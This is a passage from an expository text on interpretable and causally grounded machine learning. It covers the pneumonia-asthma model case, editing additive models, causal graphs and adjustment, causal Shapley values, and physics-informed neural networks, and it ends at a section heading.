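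*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict patients' risk of dying from pneumonia. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset their AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. On the dataset of 14,199 patients, their lead was about 0.02. The project also tried a program that learned if-then rules, which were less accurate but readable. According to one rule, patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

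The rule described a real pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that relied on the model's low risk estimate might send asthmatics home without the care that had lowered their risk.

The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned that asthma lowers the risk. They could have corrected this, for instance by retraining the networks without the asthma input, but they had no way to find out what similar patterns the networks contained. If doctors also treated pregnant women more aggressively, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The project therefore chose logistic regression for use on patients. The logistic regression model had made the same mistake about asthma, but the mistake was a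 single negative weight that the researchers could set to zero or make positive.

This well-known story rests mainly on an account from two decades later, though Caruana had worked on the project. The 1995 paper on the rule learner doesn't report the asthma rule, but it does state the general problem. Every patient in the data had been in hospital, so any model trained on them relies on the assumption that patients at low risk there would also be at low risk at home. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, including Caruana, compared 11 models on a second dataset, which included patients treated at home. A neural network did best, and they argued for seeking the highest possible predictive performance rather than concluding that a readable model is always preferable.

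### What the graphs revealed

For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 of the original 14,199 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The model had 56 terms, one for each of the 46 inputs and 10 for pairs of inputs.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Additive model with pairwise terms | 0.857 |
| Additive model without pairwise terms | 0.854 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
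| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |

The differences are small, and the comparison leaves out the neural network from the 1990s. That network led logistic regression by about 0.02 in AUC, which would put it at roughly 0.86, level with the best additive model. On this problem, the readable model seems to have given up little or no accuracy. Part of its advantage over logistic regression came from its more detailed curves. Medical experts had divided inputs such as age into ranges for the logistic regression, and when Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

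Many of the graphs agreed with medical knowledge. Predicted risk was low for patients with less than 30 units of urea nitrogen in their blood and higher for those with 50 to 200. Levels above 30 can indicate kidney damage, heart failure or internal bleeding. But the asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care. They proposed to remove or edit the two terms only if further investigation confirmed this.

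The heart-rate graph revealed another problem, which came from how the data were recorded. Risk was high for very slow and very fast heart rates, and the curve was nearly flat between 40 and 120. The researchers found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The records gave 91% of patients a rate of 0 because staff had either not measured it or assumed that it was normal. If a hospital entered a true rate of 80, the model would use a part of the curve that was not based on any patients.

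Medical knowledge sometimes suggested more than one explanation for the shape of a curve. The age curve was flat up to 50 and then rose, with small jumps at 67 and 86. The jump at 67 might reflect retirement and a change of insurance. The jump at 86 might arise because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it might be an artefact of training. The graph can't show which explanation is right, and Caruana and colleagues warn against reading such curves as causal.

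### Deleting and redrawing a term

A developer deletes a term by setting its curve to zero everywhere. The curve already averaged zero, so the average log-odds stay the same, although the average probability can shift slightly. A developer redraws a term by replacing some of its values. The asthma term has only two values, so redrawing it means choosing a new number for patients with asthma. Caruana and colleagues offered both options for asthma.

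*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool that lets people without programming skills make such edits. The user selects part of a curve and can drag it up or down, flatten it, replace it with a straight line, or delete it. The user can also force it to rise or fall throughout. The program then looks for the smallest change that achieves this, giving more weight to values that many patients share. The screen shows how each edit changes accuracy, both overall and for the patients it affects. A log records every edit and the reason for it, so that others can review or undo it.

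The team, which included physicians, used the tool on the pneumonia model. Predicted risk fell sharply after age 100, where there were few patients, so the team raised it to the level of slightly younger patients. In a sample of 5,000, the edit affected 28 people and turned two correct predictions into false alarms, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004. The team also smoothed a jump of nearly five percentage points between ages 86 and 87, and set the asthma term to zero.

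A physician on the team also edited a model, built from the records of 26,564 patients, that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its predicted risk dipped slightly at temperatures of 103 to 104°F, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether drugs would bring the fever down. The physician flattened the dip, fearing that a child might die because it had made the predicted risk too low. But the physician kept a plateau in the curve for fast breathing, even though a straight line would have looked tidier. The plateau was useful because children with asthma or bronchiolitis often breathe quickly without having sepsis.

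Banks edit models too. *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2021) explains that a regulated bank must show that each input's effect agrees with business knowledge, for example that a lower credit score goes with a higher risk of default. Wang and colleagues interviewed seven data scientists, four of them in finance, and all seven had seen counterintuitive patterns in their own models. Two said they had to remove such patterns because lenders must explain their decisions to applicants.

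Log-odds make it hard to judge how large an edit should be. Adding 0.5 to a term raises a risk of 10% to about 15%, and a risk of 50% to about 62%. *IDEA* (2026), a method for building an editable additive model from a language model's judgements, lets experts specify a factor's influence in percentage points instead. The program then adjusts the weights so that the average change in probability, as the factor goes from absent to present, matches the expert's figure. This average gives equal weight to every combination of the other factors, however rare, so the change among real cases may differ.

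### Effects that survive deletion

Deleting a term removes all of a pattern only if no other term contains part of it. The pneumonia model has inputs for both asthma and wheezing. Suppose that intensive care lowers the log-odds of death by 0.6 for asthmatics who wheeze, and that the algorithm has assigned 0.4 of this to asthma and 0.2 to wheezing. Deleting the asthma term still leaves the predicted log-odds for these patients 0.2 too low. Removing the asthma input and retraining could be worse, because the wheezing term might then absorb much of the 0.4 previously assigned to asthma.

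Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues studied such edits on a larger scale in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (2022). Their model used data from 15,589 stays at a German university hospital to predict which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. Two senior physicians and the model's developer reviewed all 85 terms in four hours, about three minutes per term. They found problems with 33 terms and removed 18 of them. Seventeen of the problematic terms were impossible to interpret, 13 contradicted medical knowledge and 8 reflected how the hospital had collected its data; some had more than one problem.

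The team removed all five single-input terms for a blood-clotting test after the histograms showed that the hospital had changed its measuring procedure. In other cases, it removed some terms but kept closely related ones. For example, it deleted two of the four terms for body temperature, and it deleted the term for the three-day variation in a measure of blood acidity but kept the one for the one-day variation. If the deleted terms reflected a misleading pattern, the remaining ones may still reflect part of it.

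After the review, the model's AUC rose from 0.646 to 0.680, which Hegselmann and colleagues took as a sign that it would work better on new patients. But an earlier version with the same 80 single-input terms and no pairwise terms had already reached 0.681, so the gain seems to come from dropping the five pairwise terms, all of which the team had found impossible to interpret. Removing the other 13 terms made almost no difference to AUC.

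The reviewers also noticed that they tended to make up explanations for curves without clear evidence, and that they trusted the algorithm more when a curve was hard to understand. Curves that fluctuated were difficult to interpret, and *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* similarly found that the number of peaks and dips accounted for 86% of the variation in how mentally demanding people found a graph. Most terms had at least one questionable feature, and Hegselmann and colleagues expected that another team would often have made different choices.

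### When an edit lowers accuracy

Hsiao and colleagues edited a model of lateral spreading, in which an earthquake liquefies wet soil and the ground slides sideways, often towards a river. They used 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. The model's five inputs included groundwater depth, shaking strength and distance to the nearest river.

Engineers know that shallow groundwater makes spreading more likely, but the model lowered the predicted risk where the water was less than 0.7 metres deep. Only 21 training sites had such shallow water, and the ground had spread at two of them. The model also lowered the predicted risk where shallow water coincided with very strong shaking. Hsiao and colleagues suspected that these sites had a more resistant type of soil, which the data did not record.

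For groundwater and shaking, the researchers kept the parts of each curve that made physical sense and fitted a smooth rising or falling curve through them. They replaced the curve for distance with a single step, reasoning that a river makes a difference only when it is close. The pairwise terms contained the same kind of error, so they also had to replace the parts of three heat maps that differed most from the new curves.

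| On test sites | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| False alarms (share of all sites) | 6.9% | 12.2% |
| Missed cases (share of all sites) | 13.2% | 12.8% |

The edits corrected 56 predictions and made 109 correct ones wrong. One of the 109 was for a site 90 metres from a river, where the ground shook hard but did not spread. The original model predicted this correctly because its term for distance and shaking lowered the log-odds of spreading by 3.7. The edited term raised them by 3.2, which made the prediction wrong. Hsiao and colleagues argue that the original model was right for the wrong physical reason, and that the edited one deserves more trust because its reasoning is sound.

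The comparison with asthma suggests otherwise, at least for predictions about Christchurch. Test accuracy is a poor measure of the pneumonia model because the recorded deaths happened under a treatment that patients might lose if doctors relied on the model. An asthmatic who survived in intensive care might not survive at home. Predictions don't change the soil under Christchurch, however, and sites that resisted one earthquake may well resist the next. Stronger shaking makes a given soil more likely to spread, but a model without soil data can't compare sites with the same soil. The edited model might do better in a city with different ground, but Hsiao and colleagues tested it only on Christchurch.

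### Whether the new curve is right

Setting the asthma term to zero treats asthmatics as patients of average risk. That probably still understates their risk, since Caruana and colleagues state that asthmatics with pneumonia are at much higher risk than others if they are not in hospital. Wang and colleagues call their edit a step in the right direction and say that further experiments are needed. The right size for the correction depends on how asthma affects risk without intensive treatment, and this effect can't be estimated from records of asthmatics who nearly all received such treatment.

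Later hospital records show a similar pattern. *Community-Acquired Pneumonia among Patients with COPD in Spain from 2016 to 2019* examined people in hospital with pneumonia who also had COPD, a chronic lung disease. Women in the study who also had asthma were less likely to die in hospital than those who didn't, even after adjustment for other known risk factors. The researchers suggest that selection bias or milder pneumonia on admission may explain this. A doctor who redraws the asthma curve therefore has little data on how high it should go and has to rely on her understanding of the disease.

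An edit can also express a preference about how to treat people. Wang and colleagues gave their seven data scientists a loan model that gave lower scores to applicants with very little debt, and suggested raising those scores. Five thought the original pattern made sense, because people with little debt may have little experience of repaying loans. Two of these five raised the scores anyway. One thought applicants should not lose points for having no debt, which may be good policy but doesn't make the predictions more accurate.

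People may also prefer their own reasoning to a more accurate model. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool for editing decision-tree rules instead of curves. In the main experiment, with 43 participants, people who could edit the rules understood the model better than those who could only read them, and brought it closer to their own views. In an earlier study with 14 people from a university, most preferred rules that followed their own logic to more accurate ones. These participants were not specialists, so doctors might behave differently. But if editors change a model to match their beliefs, it will agree with them more whether or not those beliefs are right.

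Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an edited model's performance in use matters more than its accuracy on existing data. They planned to follow the sepsis model in a large hospital. For pneumonia, Ambrosino and colleagues had already proposed a partial test in 1995. They suggested trying their model on the project's second dataset, which included patients treated at home. Even that test would provide little evidence about asthma if doctors had sent home only the asthmatics they judged safe.

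## Agreement with known causes

A model trained on hospital records, such as the pneumonia model, can predict accurately while hospital practices stay the same but be badly wrong about what would happen if they changed. Predicting the effect of a change requires knowing what causes what.

### Observing and intervening

*Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) gives the example of a student whose grade depends on how many hours she studied. A teacher who sees a high grade can infer that the student studied a lot, but adding a few points to the grade doesn't change how many hours she studied.

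Statisticians write $P(Y \mid X=x)$ for the probability of $Y$ among cases where $X$ happens to equal $x$. They write $P(Y \mid do(X=x))$ for the probability of $Y$ after an outside intervention sets $X$ to $x$. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the *do* notation. In the example, seeing a high grade changes the teacher's estimate of the hours, but awarding one does not.

A causal graph is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to their direct effects, and it shows how to get from one probability to the other. In a simple graph for the pneumonia patients, asthma ($A$) has an arrow to intensive care ($C$), because doctors take it into account, and both have arrows to death ($D$). The probability of any combination is then

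$$P(A, C, D) = P(A)\,P(C \mid A)\,P(D \mid A, C)$$

If the hospital closes its intensive care unit, $C$ is "no" for everybody. Asthma then no longer influences care, so the factor $P(C \mid A)$ drops out. The other two factors stay the same, because closing the unit doesn't change who has asthma or how patients with a given condition and level of care fare.

### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented, but they reproduce the pattern in the pneumonia data.

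| | Asthmatics | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share who get intensive care | 95% | 20% |
| Deaths among those who get it | 6% | 4% |
| Deaths among those who don't | 30% | 14% |
| Deaths overall | 7.2% | 12.0% |

The last row is a weighted average of the two above it:

$$0.95 \times 6\% + 0.05 \times 30\% = 7.2\%$$
$$0.20 \times 4\% + 0.80 \times 14\% = 12.0\%$$

Asthmatics die more often than other patients at each level of care, but less often overall, because nearly all of them get the better care. A model whose only input is whether a patient has asthma will predict a 7.2% risk of death for asthmatics and 12% for other patients, and it will do well on held-out patients from the same hospital. It correctly estimates the risk of death under existing care, $P(D \mid A)$.

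A doctor deciding whom to send home needs to know the risk of death without intensive care, $P(D \mid A, do(C=\text{no}))$. If the graph is right, this risk is 30% for asthmatics and 14% for other patients. If a hospital sent its asthmatics home because of the 7.2% figure, about four times as many of them would die.

The model's prediction that asthma lowers the risk is also causally true in this hospital. Having asthma reduces a patient's chance of dying by 4.8 percentage points because it makes intensive care more likely. This total effect has two parts. If asthmatics received intensive care as rarely as other patients do, $0.20 \times 6\% + 0.80 \times 30\% = 25.2\%$ of them would die, a direct effect of 13.2 points more than the other patients. The extra care lowers deaths from 25.2% to 7.2%, an indirect effect of −18 points. A doctor's objection that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous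 and the model's prediction can both be right, because the doctor is thinking of the direct effect and the model has learned the total effect.

The 30% figure also depends on the graph being complete. If doctors send the mildest asthmatic cases to ordinary wards, then severity affects both the care patients receive and their risk of death, and the figure applies to unusually mild cases. The other asthmatic patients might die at a higher rate without intensive care.

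### Choosing inputs by the graph

A confounder is a variable that affects both a supposed cause and its outcome. Asthma confounds the effect of intensive care on death, so a fair estimate has to compare patients with the same asthma status. Suppose 10% of patients have asthma, and 4.7% of patients in intensive care die, compared with 14.1% of the rest. Weighting the death rates of asthmatics and non-asthmatics by their shares of all patients changes these figures to 4.2% and 15.6%, so the raw comparison understates the benefit of intensive care.

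Pearl's back-door criterion is the general rule for choosing which variables to adjust for. None of them may be an effect of the supposed cause, and together they must block every back-door path, meaning every route between cause and outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the cause. Adjusting for a common cause or a link in a chain on such a route blocks it. But if two arrows on a route point into the same variable, the route is already blocked, and adjusting for that variable opens it.

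Adding an input can make a causal estimate worse because of this last case. Suppose a hospital admits people with pneumonia if they are severely ill or if they have asthma. All the admitted patients without asthma are then severely ill, while many of those with asthma are not. Asthma is therefore associated with milder pneumonia among admitted patients, even if asthma and severity are unrelated in the population. Studying only hospital patients amounts to adjusting for admission, which could be one reason asthmatics did better in the Spanish hospital records.

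The right inputs therefore depend on the question, whereas a program that selects inputs for accuracy takes whatever predicts the outcome. Even researchers who draw a causal graph don't always follow it. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* examined 72 causal graphs from 66 medical studies. In 54% of cases, the analysis adjusted for a different set of variables from the one the graph implied. Some researchers left out confounders, mostly because they had no data on them, and others added variables that were not confounders or were not in the graph.

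### When a partial dependence curve shows a causal effect

Zhao and Hastie noticed that the average behind a partial dependence curve, taken with one input set to the same value in every case, is exactly what Pearl's criterion prescribes for adjustment:

$$E[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \int E[Y \mid X_S = x_S, X_C = x_C]\; dP(x_C)$$

Here $X_S$ is the input of interest and $X_C$ is all the others. If the model predicts $Y$ well, the expectation inside the integral is roughly the model's prediction, and the whole expression is the partial dependence curve. The curve then shows the effect of changing $X_S$ in the world, if the other inputs satisfy the back-door criterion. Only domain knowledge, in the form of a causal graph, can establish that they do.

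In the invented hospital, a good model with asthma and intensive care as inputs has two partial dependence curves. The one for intensive care gives 15.6% without it and 4.2% with it, which is the correct causal effect. The one for asthma gives 11.3% without it and 23.4% with it, although asthmatics in this hospital die less often. It can't show the total effect because care is an effect of asthma, which breaks the back-door criterion. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence curves show direct effects. To draw the total effect, one needs a causal model of how the other inputs respond. (The curve's gap of about 12 points differs slightly from the 13.2 above because it averages over the care that all patients received.)

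Zhao and Hastie applied the idea to house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assumed that air pollution does not cause any of the other inputs, such as crime or distance from the centre, and that those inputs block every back-door path. Under these assumptions, prices hardly responded to pollution until it reached a fairly high level, where they dropped. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from an unmeasured confounder. They also say that the structural assumptions in their examples are their own subjective judgement, so a housing specialist might draw the causal graph differently and interpret the same curve another way.

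### Training a network towards expected effects

Developers can also use causal knowledge during training. Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors*, present CREDO, a method that penalises a network when the effects it learns differ from those an expert expects. In their example, a network predicts body mass index from calorie intake, miles run per week and other inputs. If the training data contain only keen runners who eat a lot and stay slim, the network may learn that eating more makes people thinner. The penalty is

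$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max\left\{0,\; \lVert \nabla_j f \odot M - \delta G^j \rVert_1 - \epsilon\right\}$$

For each training case $j$, $\nabla_j f$ lists the slopes of the network's output with respect to its inputs. $M$ marks the inputs about which the expert has a view, and $\delta G^j$ holds the slopes she expects. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences, and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. Training minimises the ordinary error plus a multiple of $R$, so $R$ acts as a soft constraint. The constraint applies to slopes because experts more often know the shape of an effect than its exact size.

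The penalty can apply to a direct or a total effect. Owning a dog has no direct effect on body mass, but it may have an indirect one by leading people to walk more. Constraining the total effect also requires specifying which inputs lie between dog ownership and body mass, and how they respond. In the invented hospital, an expert who constrained the total effect of asthma to be harmful would be imposing something false about the recorded patients. She would instead have to include care as an input and constrain the direct effect.

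Kancheti and colleagues first tested the method, CREDO, on simulated data about grape growing, where they knew the true effects. An ordinary network had learned direct effects for two inputs that had none. CREDO removed them almost completely, and accuracy fell only from 82.95% to 82.60%. On real data the loss of accuracy varied. Removing the direct effect of race from a model of reoffending lowered accuracy from 67.9% to 67.1%, while constraints on pollution, crime and the number of rooms in the Boston data lowered accuracy from 88.2% to 85.3%.

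The method also made some networks more robust to noise. When the researchers added heavy noise to the inputs of a model of cars' fuel economy, the model was 79.7% accurate with the penalty and 68.4% accurate without it. But with light noise the penalised network did slightly worse, and for the grapes the difference was small at every noise level. Random noise is also a milder test than a change in how hospitals treat patients.

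Kancheti and colleagues assume that the expert is right. If the expert specifies only the shape of an effect, their program chooses its size by accuracy on held-out data. In a case like asthma, this could undo much of the correction. The asthmatics in the held-out data also received intensive care, so if the model has no input for care, the smallest harmful effect allowed will fit them best.

Some developers build the causal graph into the network. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares models that use the correct graph with models that have none, in simulated multi-agent environments. The graph brought no direct gain when the models could observe everything and had matched training data. It helped when they could observe only part of the environment, and when the layout changed. As with monotonicity constraints, correct knowledge seems to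 help most where the data are incomplete.

### Attributions that follow a causal graph

Many attribution methods use Shapley values, which come from game theory. The calculation starts from the average prediction and reveals a case's inputs one at a time. An input's contribution is the change in the expected prediction when that input is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. The contributions add up to the difference between the case's prediction and the average prediction.

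The result depends on what the method assumes about inputs it has not yet revealed. Marginal Shapley values draw them from the whole dataset, as if the inputs were unrelated. Conditional ones draw them from cases that share the values already revealed. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, propose drawing them from the distribution that would follow an intervention. For a set $S$ of revealed inputs, the expected prediction is then

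$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

They illustrate this with a model of bicycle rentals that uses temperature and ignores the season, although the season affects the temperature. As an invented example, suppose the model predicts 100 extra rentals for every degree above the yearly average of 10°C, and that winter days average 2°C and autumn days 15°C. On a 13°C day in either season, the model predicts 300 rentals more than average.

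| Contribution on a 13°C day | Marginal | Causal | Causal, season always first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter: season | 0 | −400 | −800 |
| Winter: temperature | +300 | +700 | +1,100 |
| Autumn: season | 0 | +250 | +500 |
| Autumn: temperature | +300 | +50 | −200 |

The causal values reflect the fact that 13°C is warm for winter and cool for autumn, while the marginal values are the same on both days. Heskes and colleagues argue that people explain events by comparing them with what is normal in the circumstances, so the causal values better match people's explanations. They also show that four graphs can produce the same data but different causal attributions. For example, if a hidden factor drove both inputs, an intervention on one would not change the other, and the input that the model ignores would get zero attribution.

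Others, including Janzing and colleagues, hold that an explanation of an algorithm should treat its inputs as numbers fed into a formula, which leads back to the marginal values. The rental model never uses the season, so a score of −400 would mislead someone who wanted to know whether it did. This objection seems right for checking a model against domain knowledge, because causal Shapley values describe the model and the graph together. If the specialist who drew the graph finds the scores sensible, she may partly be approving her own graph. The causal values are more useful for other questions, such as how predictions would change if one input changed and the other inputs responded.

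For images, even choosing the variables is difficult. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* criticizes most causal explanations for using single pixels, because specialists have no causal beliefs about them. Larger features would be more useful, but they can share unmeasured causes, and existing methods assume they don't.

### What a robust agent must have learned

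A system might also learn causal knowledge that nobody built into it. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that under certain conditions it must learn such knowledge. They define an agent as any system that chooses a decision to maximise some utility, so a classifier is an agent whose utility is its accuracy. The environment is a causal graph with a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes. Interventions change the environment, and the agent is told what has changed. The agent's regret, $\delta$, is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible decision.

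Their first theorem concerns an agent that decides optimally after every intervention in a very large set. From its decisions alone, one can work out the graph and all the probabilities for every variable that affects the utility, directly or indirectly. The second theorem allows for small mistakes. One can then recover an approximate model, which may lack weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. Conversely, by the third theorem, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

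The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its mind, and a small invented case shows why these points carry information. An agent bets on whether a simulated patient has a disease and wins a point if it is right. It knows nothing else about the patient, so it should bet yes once the probability passes one half. Let $p$ be the unknown probability of disease. A researcher announces that she will give the patient the disease with probability $q$ and otherwise leave things alone, so the total probability is $q + (1-q)p$. If the agent switches from no to yes at $q = 0.375$, then

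$$p = \frac{0.5 - 0.375}{1 - 0.375} = 0.2$$

She then repeats the exercise after exposing the patient to a suspected cause. If the agent now switches at $q = 1/6$, the same formula gives $p = 0.4$, so exposure doubles the risk. She can infer this causal effect from the agent's bets without asking it about causes.

The theorems require demanding conditions. The agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, including those it can't observe, and with every random mixture of those interventions. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment. The theorems hold for "almost all" environments, which excludes finely tuned ones where some variable never affects the expected utility. They also assume that the agent's decision does not change the variables that determine its utility. This assumption holds for predicting whether a patient will die, but not for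 deciding whether to admit the patient, because admission affects whether the patient dies. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment.

A high score on held-out data, such as the pneumonia models achieved, therefore falls far short of what the theorems require. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that can handle fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model, but they don't prove it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) reports a related result for agents that can pursue many goals, and adds that an optimal agent concerned only with the next step need not learn how its environment changes.

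The theorems also provide little guidance on how to extract the causal model. When Richens and Everitt write that the agent has "learned" a causal model, they mean that its decisions contain the same information as one. They don't show that a network's weights hold anything resembling a graph, or where to look for it. An observer could reconstruct the graph by describing one intervention after another to the agent and recording its decisions. Richens and Everitt did this in 1,000 simulated environments, each with only two hidden yes-or-no variables. A hospital would require an enormous number of questions. The observer would also need to know that the agent's regret was low after all those interventions. To measure this, she would have to carry them out or already have a causal model she trusted.

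### Several graphs, several experts

All these methods except the theorem start from a graph, and data alone seldom determine one. If $X$ affects $Y$ and $Y$ affects $Z$, then $X$ and $Z$ are correlated, but the correlation disappears among cases with the same value of $Y$. The same is true if $Z$ affects $Y$ and $Y$ affects $X$, or if $Y$ affects both $X$ and $Z$. Observational data cannot distinguish these three graphs, however much we collect. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026) describes the usual way to summarise such a family of graphs. A link gets an arrowhead only if it points the same way in every graph that fits the data, and a causal claim follows from the data only if it is true in all of those graphs.

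In the asthma example, each variable is linked to both of the others, and all six ways of ordering them fit the records equally well. Domain knowledge gives the correct order, since asthma comes before intensive care and death comes last. Domain knowledge is harder to apply to larger graphs. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* reviewed 234 articles in health research and found that the published graphs had 12 variables on average. A graph of that size has 66 possible arrows, and each missing arrow is a claim that one variable has no direct effect on another. Some graphs included 12% of the possible arrows and others included all of them. In the medical journals mentioned above, only 15% of graphs came with published evidence for their arrows, and 70% came with no justification.

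The Coronary Drug Project, a trial of heart drugs, is a rare case in which experts' choice of confounders can be checked against a known answer. Among men who received a placebo, those who took their pills reliably had a death rate 13.1 percentage points lower than those who didn't. A placebo should hardly prevent deaths, so nearly all of this gap must reflect other differences between the men. Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024), in *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, recount that the trial's researchers adjusted for the confounders they had identified in 1980 and still found a gap of 9.4 points. Later researchers chose confounders differently, used better statistical methods and reduced the gap to 2.5 points. A model that agreed with the experts of 1980 would have implied that taking the placebo prevented many deaths.

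Experts working at the same time also differ. According to *Let's DAG in*, a guide to causal graphs for behavioural ecologists, 174 research teams analysed the same two datasets and reported effects of very different sizes, some in opposite directions. One of the main reasons was that they included different variables.

Agreement between experts can also look better than it is. In *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026), annotators reviewed causal graphs that a language model had drawn of events during hospital stays, and decided which arrows to keep. When one annotator kept an arrow, the other agreed 90% of the time, but when one deleted an arrow, the other agreed only 20% of the time. This was little better than chance: about 89% of all ratings were "keep", so two people deciding at random in those proportions would have matched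 89% of the keeps and 11% of the deletions. The sample was small, and seven of the eight disputed arrows were about whether an event before discharge had delayed the discharge or merely preceded it.

Language models could supply causal graphs more cheaply than experts. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models against six published graphs by asking, for each pair of variables, whether one directly causes the other. The models' answers contained far too many arrows. They included a direct arrow for 40.0% of the pairs where the effect was only indirect and 36.0% of those where it ran the other way, compared with 28.2% of other pairs without an arrow in the published graph. More than 80% of the mistakes about indirect and reversed effects came with a reported confidence of at least 80%. On the largest graph, with 186 variables,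 fewer than 2% of the models' arrows were correct.

These models had downloadable weights and at most 72 billion parameters, so the strongest current systems may do better. Accuracy also depends on the type of question. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), a language model correctly answered 93.3% of questions about which way an arrow points, but only 66.4% of questions about whether there is an arrow. For instance, a model may reasonably predict that a kinked breathing tube affects blood flow through the lungs, although the reference graph has no causal link between the two. This suggests using language models, and perhaps people too, mainly to choose the direction of links already found in the data. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) proposes asking an expert about one link at a time, choosing the questions that should narrow down the possible graphs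 fastest.

Where experts still disagree, researchers can work out what holds whichever expert is right, even if it isn't much. In the invented hospital, suppose specialists disagree about how doctors chose patients for intensive care, and agree only that it never kills anyone who would have lived without it. Of every 1,000 asthmatics, the 72 who died would then have died without intensive care too, so the risk without it is at least 7.2%. It could be as high as 96.5%, if all 950 who received intensive care would have died without it, in addition to the 15 who died on ordinary wards. The same reasoning puts the risk for other patients between 12% and 31.2%. Because the two ranges overlap, the records alone don't show that asthmatics are in greater danger at home. To find out, researchers would have to ask the doctors why they kept 50 of the 1,000 asthmatics out of intensive care.

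## Building physical laws into a model

Physical laws are among the most secure kinds of domain knowledge. Specialists seldom dispute the conservation of mass, even when they disagree about a causal graph. Because physical laws are written as equations, a developer can state exactly what a model must satisfy. She can penalise the model for breaking an equation, correct its outputs to obey it, or build the law into the model's structure.

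### A penalty for breaking an equation

A physics-informed neural network takes a place or time as its input and predicts a physical quantity there, such as temperature. Its loss has a data term and an equation term:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(u_\theta(x_i)-u_i\right)^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(R[u_\theta](x_j)\right)^2$$

Here $u_\theta$ is the network and $u_i$ is a measurement at the point $x_i$. The residual $R$ measures how far the network's output is from satisfying the equation at $x_j$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this soft constraint.

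Take a cup of coffee that cools at a rate proportional to how much warmer it is than the room. The residual is then

$$R = \frac{dT}{dt} + k\,(T - T_{\text{room}})$$

Suppose the room is at 20°C and $k$ is 0.05 per minute. The network predicts that after ten minutes the coffee is at 60°C and losing 3 degrees a minute. The law requires a loss of 0.05 × 40 = 2 degrees a minute, so the residual is −1 and adds 1 to the second sum. Software can calculate the slope directly from the network. The points $x_j$ can include times when nobody measured the coffee's temperature, so the equation can constrain the network there too. This penalty applies at each point separately, whereas the penalty of Claes and colleagues applied to a network's average response, so opposite errors could cancel out.

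*Critical Investigation of Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks* (2022) traces the approach to Dissanayake and Phan-Thien, van Milligen and colleagues, and Raissi and colleagues. Their loss functions also penalise errors at the boundary of the region, where the solution must take known values.

The weights are hard to choose. A network that predicts 20°C at all times satisfies the cooling law perfectly, because coffee at room temperature doesn't cool. Only the measurements rule this answer out, so if there are few of them and $\lambda$ is large, training can settle close to it. If $\lambda$ is too small, the law has little effect on the network. The right value also depends on the units. Measuring time in seconds instead of minutes makes the residual 60 times smaller and its square 3,600 times smaller, so the same $\lambda$ gives a much weaker constraint. *Investigating and Mitigating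 Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks (PINNs)* (2022) warns that such differences in scale can severely slow learning or prevent it. According to *Reliability-Aware Hard–Soft Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), too small a weight on the boundary leaves errors there, too large a weight overrides the equation in the interior, and nobody knows the right weights in advance.

Training can also fail because the equation term makes the loss hard to minimise. In *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) found that penalties containing derivatives can make the problem ill-conditioned, meaning that the loss changes steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. An algorithm that moves downhill in small steps then makes little progress. The networks were flexible enough to represent the right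 solution, but training didn't find it. One remedy was to start with an easy version of the equation and make it harder during training. As with any soft constraint, someone has to check how well the finished network satisfies the equation, preferably by measuring the residual at points that training did not use.

### Correcting the outputs

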